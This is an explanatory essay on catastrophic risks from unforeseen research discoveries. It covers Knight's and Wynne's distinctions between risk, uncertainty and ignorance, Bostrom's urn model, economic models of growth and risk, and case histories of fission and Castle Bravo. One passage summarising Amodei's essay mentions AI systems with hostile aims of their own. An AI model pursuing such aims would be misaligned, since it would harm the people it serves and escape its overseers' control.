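# Unforeseen Dangers from Frontier Scientific Research

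## The claim that research can release dangers nobody foresaw

Exploratory research is research whose results, and therefore consequences, nobody can specify beforehand. Most of it does no harm, and much of medicine, farming and industry depends on it. Some of it has produced unforeseen hazards, which are ways of causing harm that nobody had identified when the research began. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans, seemed inert and harmless until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer.

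Some philosophers, scientists and AI developers argue that an unforeseen hazard could one day cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to a large share of humanity or to civilisation as a whole. In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. Some possible discoveries would do very great harm.
2. Nobody can recognise some of those discoveries as dangerous before making them.
3. Research continues, so people keep making discoveries.
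4. Nobody can withdraw a discovery once it is out.
5. So there is some chance of a catastrophe that no list of known dangers includes.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "some chance" could mean one in ten per century or one in a billion, and the premises don't establish which. Premise 1 has no clear historical example. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that no invention appears to have destroyed the civilisation that made it, and leaves open whether a future one would. On premise 4, he writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." That is truer of knowledge than of products, since a government can take a chemical off the market but the knowledge of how to make it remains.

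The argument depends mostly on premise 2. It requires discoveries that are both very harmful and impossible to recognise as dangerous in advance, because people can take ordinary precautions against even a terrible danger if they see it coming.

People who hold this view often add that the chance of unforeseen danger rises as laboratories create conditions that have never occurred in nature, such as new temperatures and densities, new molecules, or new kinds of organism. This claim does not follow from the five lines above and needs separate evidence, but the reasoning behind it is reasonable enough. If something has happened countless times in nature without disaster, that is some reason to think it safe even when nobody fully understands it, and a novel experiment lacks that reassurance.

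### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is close to unique. The first experiment of its kind is almost by definition a case of uncertainty.

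A person facing Knight's uncertainty can usually name the possible outcomes but lacks odds for them. Knight noticed that something lay beyond this. In one sentence, he added to his list of factors occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Later writers on science policy call that leftover "ignorance". Brian Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, a talk that draws on his 1992 paper, distinguishes it from risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probability of an effect and its consequences, and can multiply the two (R = p × C). Under uncertainty, they may know the possible effects but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know some of the key effects, and so do not know which questions to ask.

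An assessor with a complete list of effects would add up one product for each, p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ and so on. Under uncertainty, the assessor cannot fill in the probabilities with any confidence and should give a wide range. Under ignorance, a term is missing from the sum, and widening the ranges on the other terms does not reliably make up for it. Leaving the term out has the same effect on the total as judging the harm impossible, even though nobody made that judgement. Wynne gives the example of CFCs. The people who assessed them in the 1960s did not know that the gases would rise into the stratosphere, or what reactions would follow there under ultraviolet light.

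Andy Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, describes ignorance as the state in which "we don't know what we don't know". He also describes ambiguity, where experts disagree about what counts as a harm or which question to ask. For example, "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" can have different answers. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, an article on disaster insurance, explains his scheme in terms of how much people know about the possible outcomes and about their likelihoods. In a state of ignorance, people know little about either.

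The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that policy-makers almost always have subjective probabilities, and that they should use even weakly supported ones if those are the best available. This is a fair reply to Knight but a weaker one to Wynne and Stirling. People can assign a probability to a leak, an explosion or an infection, but if nobody has thought of an effect, they can at most assign a probability to "something else", and they have very little to base it on.

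Such effects are popularly called "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a press briefing in 2002, when a journalist asked about reports that no direct link existed between Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld recalls in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, that he heard a variant of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA. A post to a linguists' mailing list, *unknown unknowns*, quotes an earlier use from a 1969 US Senate hearing, in a discussion of the final cost of defence contracts.

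The same phrase caused some irritation at a public meeting in London the year before Rumsfeld's briefing. According to Wynne, a speaker for a government biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee advising on the release of genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns in modified plants. The chair asked which unknowns. The speaker answered that nobody could specify them in advance and that people had only their experience of other technologies to go on. The speaker then suggested that the committee attach a warning to its advice to ministers. The chair refused, saying that scientists had to be specific and could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

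Wynne tells this story to criticize the chair, but the chair had a point, because an objection that applies equally to every new technology doesn't help anyone choose between them. Still, the commission's speaker was not asking for a veto, and the committee could easily have added a sentence admitting the limits of the assessment. Wynne's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees, although nobody can measure it precisely. He expects more surprises, for example, where firms hurry to earn money from immature research. If he is right, the question "which unknowns?" has a partial answer, because people can say where to expect more unknowns even if nobody can name them.

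### Three routes to harm

A dangerous discovery can do its damage in several ways, and the premises apply differently to each.

The experiment itself may do the harm, by starting a process or releasing an organism that the researchers cannot stop. One run in one laboratory would be enough, even if nobody intended the harm or adopted the result. Premise 4 hardly matters here, because the damage comes before anyone could consider withdrawing the discovery. There may also be no mild first case to learn from.

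A finding can also make deliberate destruction easier. Nothing goes wrong in the laboratory, the researchers publish, and someone else uses what they found. Bostrom's example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. He argues that secrecy would eventually have failed, because other physicists would have had the same insight, and that many cities would have been destroyed. In cases like this, the harm depends on how many people want to cause it and how hard it is to do, and premise 4 matters a great deal.

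The remaining route is ordinary use, in which a product spreads before anyone notices its side effect. Bostrom allows for this too, with a profitable process that does disastrous harm worldwide and that governments find hard to regulate. Nobody has to intend the harm. Doctors and regulators will probably catch a product that makes its users ill within a week. But a product whose effect takes thirty years to show, or shows up far from where people use it, may be in use everywhere before anyone notices the harm.

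Evidence about one route is little help in assessing the others. A calculation that a particle collider cannot start a runaway process, for example, does not show that a pesticide is safe.

### Unforeseen, misjudged and neglected hazards

People often call a technological harm unforeseeable when somebody had foreseen it. This matters a lot for the argument above, so it helps to separate three grades of foresight, using invented examples.

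- Unforeseen hazard: nobody had identified the way of causing harm when the research began. Chemists make an enzyme to digest waste plastic, and years later its residue turns out to kill the bacteria that keep soil fertile, by a mechanism no biologist knew of.
- Misjudged hazard: people identified the danger in advance but got its size or likelihood wrong. A team calculates that pollen from a modified crop will travel fifty metres, and it travels five kilometres.
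- Neglected hazard: some people identified the danger and those in charge did not act. A toxicologist reports that a new solvent damages the liver, and the company files the report and sells the solvent.

Only unforeseen hazards support premise 2. Better calculation might have prevented the pollen mistake, and better management might have prevented the solvent problem, but in the enzyme case nobody knew of a risk to calculate or to warn managers about.

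Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones, partly because of hindsight. Rumsfeld calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 an unknown unknown, but as Shirin Elahi observed in *Here be dragons. . . exploring the ‘unknown unknowns’* (2011), people tend to recast such shocks afterwards as more predictable. After almost any disaster, a diligent historian can find a letter from someone who was worried beforehand. A fair test is whether the writer described how the harm would happen or only said that something might go wrong.

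Whether a danger counts as unforeseen also depends on the date. Wynne presents the damage to the ozone layer as a case of ignorance, while Stirling, writing about the same family of chemicals, describes early warnings from dissenters. Both can be right, since nobody may have identified the danger at the start, but some people had identified it before officials accepted it.

The European Environment Agency, a body of the European Union, has published two volumes of case histories that bear on how often dangers are truly unforeseen. The conclusions to the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), separate costly consequences that people did not foresee, and sometimes could not have foreseen, from the many cases where people plainly ignored warnings, some of them "loud and late". The second volume, published under the same title in 2013, says that in most of the cases in the two books,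 early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

Taken at face value, the European Environment Agency's cases suggest that neglected warnings are more common than dangers nobody foresaw. But the agency chose its cases to teach lessons about heeding warnings, as the title of its books indicates, so they are a poor guide to how often each failure occurs. The first of its twelve lessons is that policy-makers should acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as to uncertainty and risk. The agency also noted that ignorance is the source of scientific discoveries as well as nasty surprises. A rule that allowed only research with foreseeable results would stop exploratory research altogether.

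### How this differs from concern about known dangers

Most current work on dangerous technology, and on AI in particular, concerns known dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Because these capabilities have been named, people can write tests for them, decide what result would be too high, and prepare safeguards for when a system reaches that level. The safety frameworks of AI companies broadly work this way. Nobody can write a test for an effect that nobody has thought of, so precautions against unforeseen hazards have to be general, such as going slowly, releasing things in stages and watching for anything odd. It is hard to tell whether these precautions are working. The case for worrying about unforeseen hazards also rests on history, analogy and inference rather than on test results that others can check. A person could consistently take known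 capabilities seriously but not unforeseen hazards, or the reverse.

At least one head of a leading AI company takes both seriously. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks readers to imagine that fifty million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. These people stand for the AI systems he thinks may arrive within a few years. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Four of his five answers are named dangers: AI systems with hostile aims of their own, terrorists who use AI to destroy, a dictator or company that uses it to seize power, and economic disruption through mass unemployment or concentrated wealth.

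He describes the fifth section as a catchall for unknown unknowns, especially things that go wrong as an indirect result of faster science and technology. If the other dangers are under control, he expects a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade, and problems that "may come at us fast". He says that no list of them could be complete and offers three illustrations:

- Rapid advances in biology could lengthen life greatly or raise human intelligence, and an attempt to make people cleverer might also make them unstable or hungry for power. He mentions digital copies of human minds here as well.
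- AI could change daily life for the worse without anyone attacking anyone. Amodei wonders about AI systems that invent a religion and convert millions, about addiction to AI companions, and about people who let a system tell them what to do and say at every moment.
- People might fail to find a purpose in a world where machines do everything better. He thinks they can find one, provided society stops tying self-worth to economic value.

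These are mostly social and biological changes. None is a laboratory disaster, and nearly all would arrive through things people choose to buy or use, so they most resemble the product that spreads before anyone notices its side effect. They are also no longer unknown unknowns, since Amodei has named them. They illustrate the sort of thing he has in mind, but they are not evidence that anything of the sort will happen. He writes at the outset that he means to convey neither certainty nor even likelihood. In his section on economic disruption he goes through a series of defences, but here he offers little more than the hope that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent such problems.

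Amodei adds speed to the argument. If every discovery carried the same small chance of disaster, making a century of discoveries in ten years would bring the danger forward without adding to it. Speed does add to the danger when harm takes time to show. If a side effect takes twenty years to appear, a society that does a century's research in a decade will have built far more on the product by then, and will find it far harder to give up. Wynne's remark about commercial haste supports this. Much depends on whether the means of noticing harm speed up too, as Amodei hopes. Some cannot speed up much, because a cancer that takes thirty years to develop will take thirty years however fast research moves, though better prediction might partly replace the waiting.

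## Theoretical models of discovery and disaster

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a discovery that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn a great many balls, most of them white and none black. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls to luck, since he sees no sign that anyone has been especially careful. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

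His vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is more or less the world as it is now, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

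Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts more than a decade. This threshold is very high, though still well short of extinction. Fifteen per cent of the people alive today is about 1.2 billion. By Bostrom's reckoning, that share is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, while the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 per cent or less.

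Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This position is modest but hard to refute, because drawing any number of white balls would not prove that the urn has no black ones.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the harm comes about. Three of his types depend on what people want or what they stand to gain:

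- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can devastate civilisation. The nuclear bomb made from a battery, metal and glass is his main example. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy it needs to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.
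- In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to cause destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever side struck first would come through relatively unharmed. Fear alone could then have started a war.
- In Type-2b, a great many people each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. His example is a climate several times more sensitive than the real one, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

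Bostrom's Type-0 is the closest to an unforeseen hazard. A technology carries a hidden risk, and by default, discovering the technology leads people to devastate civilisation by accident. Bostrom treats this as the extreme case of Type-1, in which the devastation requires no malicious people, only ordinary, responsible ones who go ahead after an ordinary amount of checking. His example is a particle physics experiment that destroys the planet by converting its ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form built partly from strange quarks. He says that analysis gives this a completely negligible chance, unless the analysis has a hidden flaw.

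He also requires that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, meaning that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to agree on what to do. He applies this condition to an altered history of the first atomic bomb, in which physicists know of a 1 per cent chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere and could settle the question with ten more years of study. They might still go ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Because rivalry would drive that decision, the case also fits Type-2a.

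Neither example is strictly an unforeseen hazard. Physicists had thought of both dangers and calculated how likely they were, so a disaster would have meant that they had misjudged the risk. Type-0 therefore includes misjudged hazards as well as unforeseen ones. Such examples are hard to avoid, since anyone who can describe a Type-0 hazard has already identified it.

### Does danger rise with the level of technology?

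The urn model alone gives no reason to think later draws are riskier than earlier ones. People who expect the danger to rise usually cite unprecedented conditions, the growing power of single actions, or the shrinking time between a discovery and its wide use.

Bostrom thinks the risk of accidental devastation from a new invention is usually negligible but could be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates historically unprecedented conditions. CFCs fit this description, since they do not occur in nature in significant quantities. He notes that they are also very potent greenhouse gases and imagines a world in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed.

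Novelty is weak evidence of danger. A lack of precedent leaves one less reason to think an experiment is safe, but most new drugs, alloys and plastics are also unprecedented. For novelty to make research more dangerous as technology advances, a growing share of research would have to enter unprecedented conditions, or those conditions would have to become more extreme. This is plausible in parts of physics and biology, but an increase in the amount of research isn't enough to imply it.

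People have worried about the growing power of single actions since at least 1955. That year, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in an essay that new technologies keep widening the area people can affect, so that misuse in any one country endangers all the others. Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, discusses the essay in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a report on whether faster science is desirable.

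In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not yet seen data showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

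There is good evidence that states can do more damage than they once could, but no clear evidence that individuals can. This evidence concerns only weapons. The harm from a laboratory accident depends on how far an effect can spread by itself, which lethality per dollar does not measure. A flat trend is also weak evidence against a black ball, which would be a sudden break in the trend.

A shorter gap between discovery and wide use would leave people less time to notice harm. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The warning time could be hours or days, whereas states can take decades to negotiate an agreement. But his example is about information, which spreads almost instantly. A product that requires factories, licences or training will spread more slowly, and fast communication also helps people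 report side effects or distribute remedies. The argument is therefore strong for dangerous knowledge and for things that people can copy easily, but weak for much else.

### A million discoveries

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the number of discoveries from the speed at which people make them. Suppose that scientists make one million discoveries, and that each has an independent chance of one in ten million of causing a catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that all of them turn out harmless is

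(1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

which leaves a chance of catastrophe of about 9.5 per cent.

If scientists take a century to make a million discoveries, they make 10,000 a year and the risk of disaster is about 0.1 per cent a year. If they take a decade, they make 100,000 a year and the risk is about 1 per cent a year. The annual risk is ten times as high in the faster case but lasts a tenth as long, so the total risk is 9.5 per cent either way.

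Faster research changes the total risk of disaster only if it changes the risk per discovery. Suppose one discovery in a million is dangerous, and researchers working at the slower pace catch nine in ten of those before they do great harm. The risk per discovery is then one in ten million. If researchers catch only half when they hurry, the total risk rises to about 39 per cent. If faster science improves the defences so that they catch nineteen in twenty, it falls to about 5 per cent.

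### Jones and Russian roulette

Economists have asked when a society should accept this sort of gamble. Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, starts with what he calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation consists of one person, who lives for one period and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. With a small probability π it kills the person. Someone who does no research keeps the same consumption and runs no risk. To a good approximation, research is worthwhile when

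g > [π / (1 − π)] × (value of a period of life ÷ consumption)

The gain has to exceed the probability of disaster multiplied by the value people place on being alive relative to their consumption.

Whether research continues depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, which Jones represents with a parameter γ (gamma). If γ is below 1, the value of life rises only in step with consumption, and research continues forever if the gain is large enough relative to the risk. If γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so poor generations take the risk, but research stops once people are rich enough.

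For example, suppose γ is 2 and each round of research raises consumption by 2 per cent but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Under Jones's formula, research stops once people are about 21 times as rich as someone whose life is barely worth living. If the chance of death is one in ten thousand, it stops at about 201 times. Reducing the risk postpones the stopping point but does not remove it, because as people get richer they gain less from extra consumption and would lose more by dying.

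Jones acknowledges the main limitation, that research also saves lives. In his fuller model, researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or reduce mortality, and a rich society moves more scientists to the life-saving work. Consumption growth might slow from 4 per cent to 1 per cent a year, but it doesn't stop.

The roulette model represents catastrophe only loosely in other ways. In the model, a disaster kills one generation, another is born in the next period, and no generation cares about those that follow. Everyone also knows π, but people facing an unforeseen hazard do not.

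### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on speed

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), uses a stricter threshold than Bostrom's and considers only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. It distinguishes state risk, which depends on the level of technology, from transition risk, which depends on how fast people are developing new technology. The yearly chance of war in a world with nuclear weapons is a state risk, while the chance that an experiment goes wrong is a transition risk.

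For state risk, they argue that faster progress is usually safer. The cumulative hazard is the yearly hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. If one level has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, fifty years there carry a risk of catastrophe of about 4.9 per cent, and ten years carry about 1 per cent. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. If it falls quickly enough, faster progress reduces people's total exposure before they reach safety.

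Stagnation is fatal in the long run, since even a small constant yearly risk of catastrophe accumulates to near certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks recurred often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably lead to nuclear war.

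They also suggest that the hazard might fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises and later falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Clancy lists some evidence that rich countries have moved toward safety for decades, including a growing share of research spending on health and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules.

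All this holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is a safety factor that falls with calendar time t as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. If technology speeds up so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, but x falls at the same rate as before, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

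In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objected that governments may build dangerous technology for fear of conquest, however rich their citizens are. Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and a very high peak lies ahead. Stagnation is eventually fatal, but that can take a long time. At a hazard of one in ten thousand a year, people have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, which somebody could reasonably prefer to a single century with an even chance of catastrophe.

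A rich society can buy protection against known dangers and pay for general measures such as monitoring for new diseases. But if nobody has identified a danger, the society won't know which experiment to avoid, however rich it is.

An experiment that goes wrong at the moment of discovery is a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general case for speeding up research when the risk is of this kind. If each experiment carries a risk that doesn't depend on how many others are under way, as in Jones's roulette, then running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. The million-discovery example has the same result.

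According to a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation. This means that doubling the number of experiments a year more than doubles the yearly hazard. If the hazard from the million discoveries rose with the square of the rate, doing a century's work in a decade would multiply the yearly hazard by a hundred for a tenth of the time, raising the total risk from 9.5 to about 63 per cent. One reason to expect a convex hazard is that safety staff could be overstretched, though laboratories working at the same time can also learn from each other's mistakes.

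In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good reason not to assume that slower growth is always safer, but it does not show whether the present rate is too high or too low.

### Clancy's costs and benefits

Clancy asks whether a philanthropist who sped up science would do more good than harm. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science raises incomes and improves health enough to do about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

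He weighs this against one danger, that science will soon allow more people to engineer viruses much deadlier than any in nature. He assumes that the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe will jump at some point, beginning what he calls "the time of perils", and that faster science makes this happen sooner.

If the new perils cannot end civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harms unless those perils add more than about 0.15 per cent a year to mortality. At today's population that is roughly 12 million extra deaths every year, and the forecasts that Clancy considers the best available are much lower. The conclusion holds when he changes his assumptions about population growth, the effects of science on health and when the perils begin.

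Whether faster science does more good than harm becomes much less clear once Clancy allows for the end of civilisation. The answer depends on how much the distant future is worth and on whose forecasts he uses, since subject experts gave a risk of extinction about 140 times as high as generalist forecasters did. With the experts' figures, in one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the lower figures, which Clancy leans towards, only someone who put a very high value on the distant future would object to faster science.

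Clancy's comparison of benefits and dangers is somewhat lopsided for judging unforeseen hazards. He estimates the benefits from the historical record, which includes unexpected ones, such as chance discoveries in medicine. The record also includes past harmful surprises, to the extent that they reduced incomes or health. But the future danger in his model is a known dangerous capability, and the model leaves out any surprise worse than those so far.

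### Objections to the urn

Critics of the urn model often point out that research supplies defences as well as dangers, and Bostrom agrees. In his account, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers a dangerous technology and closes when protection becomes affordable. He therefore favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

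Differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, works only if people can guess which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom admits that the idea doesn't quite make sense in his original urn model, where each ball is an invention and its colour, which shows how harmful it is, comes as a complete surprise. He suggests that the balls might have different textures that give a clue to their colour. An unforeseen hazard may give no clue, and then the best option is to build defences that work against many kinds of threat. Those defences must also be ready in time. A terrorist may need to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach most of the world. No defence invented afterwards could help against an experiment that destroyed the planet immediately.

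Von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate good technology from bad for long. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is coming soon.

Others object that stopping research means losing its benefits. Bostrom accepts this too, and thinks a complete halt to invention would be so great a loss that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. A halt would also leave existing dangers in place. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, a pause stops the risk from moving to a new level, but the risk from staying at the current level continues, though it falls as safety researchers learn more. These are good arguments against halting research in general, but much weaker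 ones against giving up one especially dangerous line of work, which might mean losing very little.

Much of a discovery's danger depends on the society that uses it, but the urn also makes danger look like a fixed property of the discovery. A cheap method for making a pathogen is far more dangerous in a world that takes years to produce a vaccine than in one that takes weeks. Discoveries also depend on one another. Bostrom concedes much of this. His hypothesis is about what happens under present political conditions, and he suggests imagining strings between some of the balls and a crowd of prospectors reaching into the urn. These changes make the model more realistic but less useful for prediction, since the chance of disaster now depends on politics and the order of discoveries. The simple urn still fits some Type-0 hazards. For example, politics affects whether anyone builds a machine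 that might turn ordinary matter into strange matter, but not whether that conversion is physically possible.

Hanson is more concerned about what people will do with the idea. Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect civilisation against vulnerabilities in general, though he presents this as one consideration among several and gives no overall verdict. Hanson replies that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy and that stronger government has its own dangers. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against unlikely disasters that would justify less. His caution seems especially apt for Type-0 vulnerabilities, because closer surveillance of the public would do little to stop an accident in an approved experiment. Bostrom notes that leaders with such powers might become either more or less prone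 to foolish decisions that increase this kind of risk.

None of these models can establish how large the risk is. Jones's π and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate are inputs, as is the one in ten million in the worked example, and the results depend heavily on them. With a million discoveries, different chances per discovery give very different totals:

| Chance of catastrophe per discovery | Total chance |
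| --- | --- |
| One in a million | 63% |
| One in ten million | 9.5% |
| One in a hundred million | 1% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% |

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Clancy does use real estimates in his model, but he has to take them from forecasters whose figures differ by a factor of 140, and who were forecasting a danger they could already identify.

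## Case histories from physics and chemistry

The famous cases from the history of research show what sort of mistakes researchers make, how much harm followed, and whether anyone had identified the danger beforehand. They can't supply the chance of disaster that models of discovery need, because people remember these cases for having gone wrong or having seemed about to.

### Nuclear fission

In 1933 most physicists did not expect to get useful energy out of the atomic nucleus. They could break up light nuclei by firing protons at them, but protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other. Almost all the protons missed, and the experimenters used far more energy than they released. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, said in a speech that September that anyone who looked to this process for power was talking "moonshine".

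A newspaper report of the speech annoyed Szilard, who, according to Bostrom, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. He proposed to use neutrons, which carry no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two more, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

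Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but nobody tested her idea. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split in two. Within months, physicists showed that each split released more than one neutron.

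Physicists missed fission for four years because every nuclear reaction they knew of chipped only a small fragment off the nucleus. Rutherford correctly judged that bombarding atoms with protons was a poor way to produce energy, but he wrongly extended that conclusion to every method anyone might find.

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, but Bostrom notes that 70,000 warheads existed at the peak of the Cold War.

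Fission was unforeseen when Fermi's group began its experiments. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and Szilard had worked out the chain reaction in principle, but neither could have told Fermi or Hahn which experiment to avoid. After Hahn and Strassmann's result, several physicists saw within weeks that it could lead to a weapon. Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish on chain reactions, but a French group published anyway. Fission is therefore good evidence that people cannot always recognise a dangerous discovery before making it. The harm in 1945, however, was foreseen and intended, and came more than six years after the discovery.

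### Castle Bravo

In November 1952 the United States tested Mike, an experimental hydrogen bomb, in the Marshall Islands. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that scientists met before the test to discuss whether the explosion might set off an undersea landslide and a tsunami. They also evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll. No tsunami came, and surveys found no fallout from Mike on Ujelang. Partly because of these results, and partly because of budget cuts, the planners of the next series, Operation Castle, decided they could test without evacuating the neighbouring atolls.

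The first Castle test, Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres).

The usual explanation is that the designers treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert. About 40 per cent of the fuel's lithium was lithium-6, which they expected to react, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits against particle colliders, gives this explanation, as does Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

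Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this story is false. When Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and physicists at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The story did have some basis, because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

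Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers had poor data on how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, but they admit that nobody may ever know. Their paper leaves the detailed calculation to a separate laboratory report, so readers have to take some of their account on trust, though Livermore's agreement makes it more credible. If they are right, people have misidentified the mistake for decades and drawn their lessons from the wrong one.

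The size of the explosion was not a complete surprise either. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers had calculated a maximum yield as well as a likely one, and that the actual yield of 15 megatons did not exceed the maximum. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had based the safety distances for aircraft on an even higher figure, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have saved lives.

They also argue that Bravo would have dropped fallout on the nearest inhabited atolls even if its yield had been as expected. Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not much different from Bravo's. The more serious mistake was about how the fallout would behave. Most of Mike's debris had seemed to disappear into the upper atmosphere, but Bravo exploded on a coral reef, and its debris came down much sooner than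 the planners expected.

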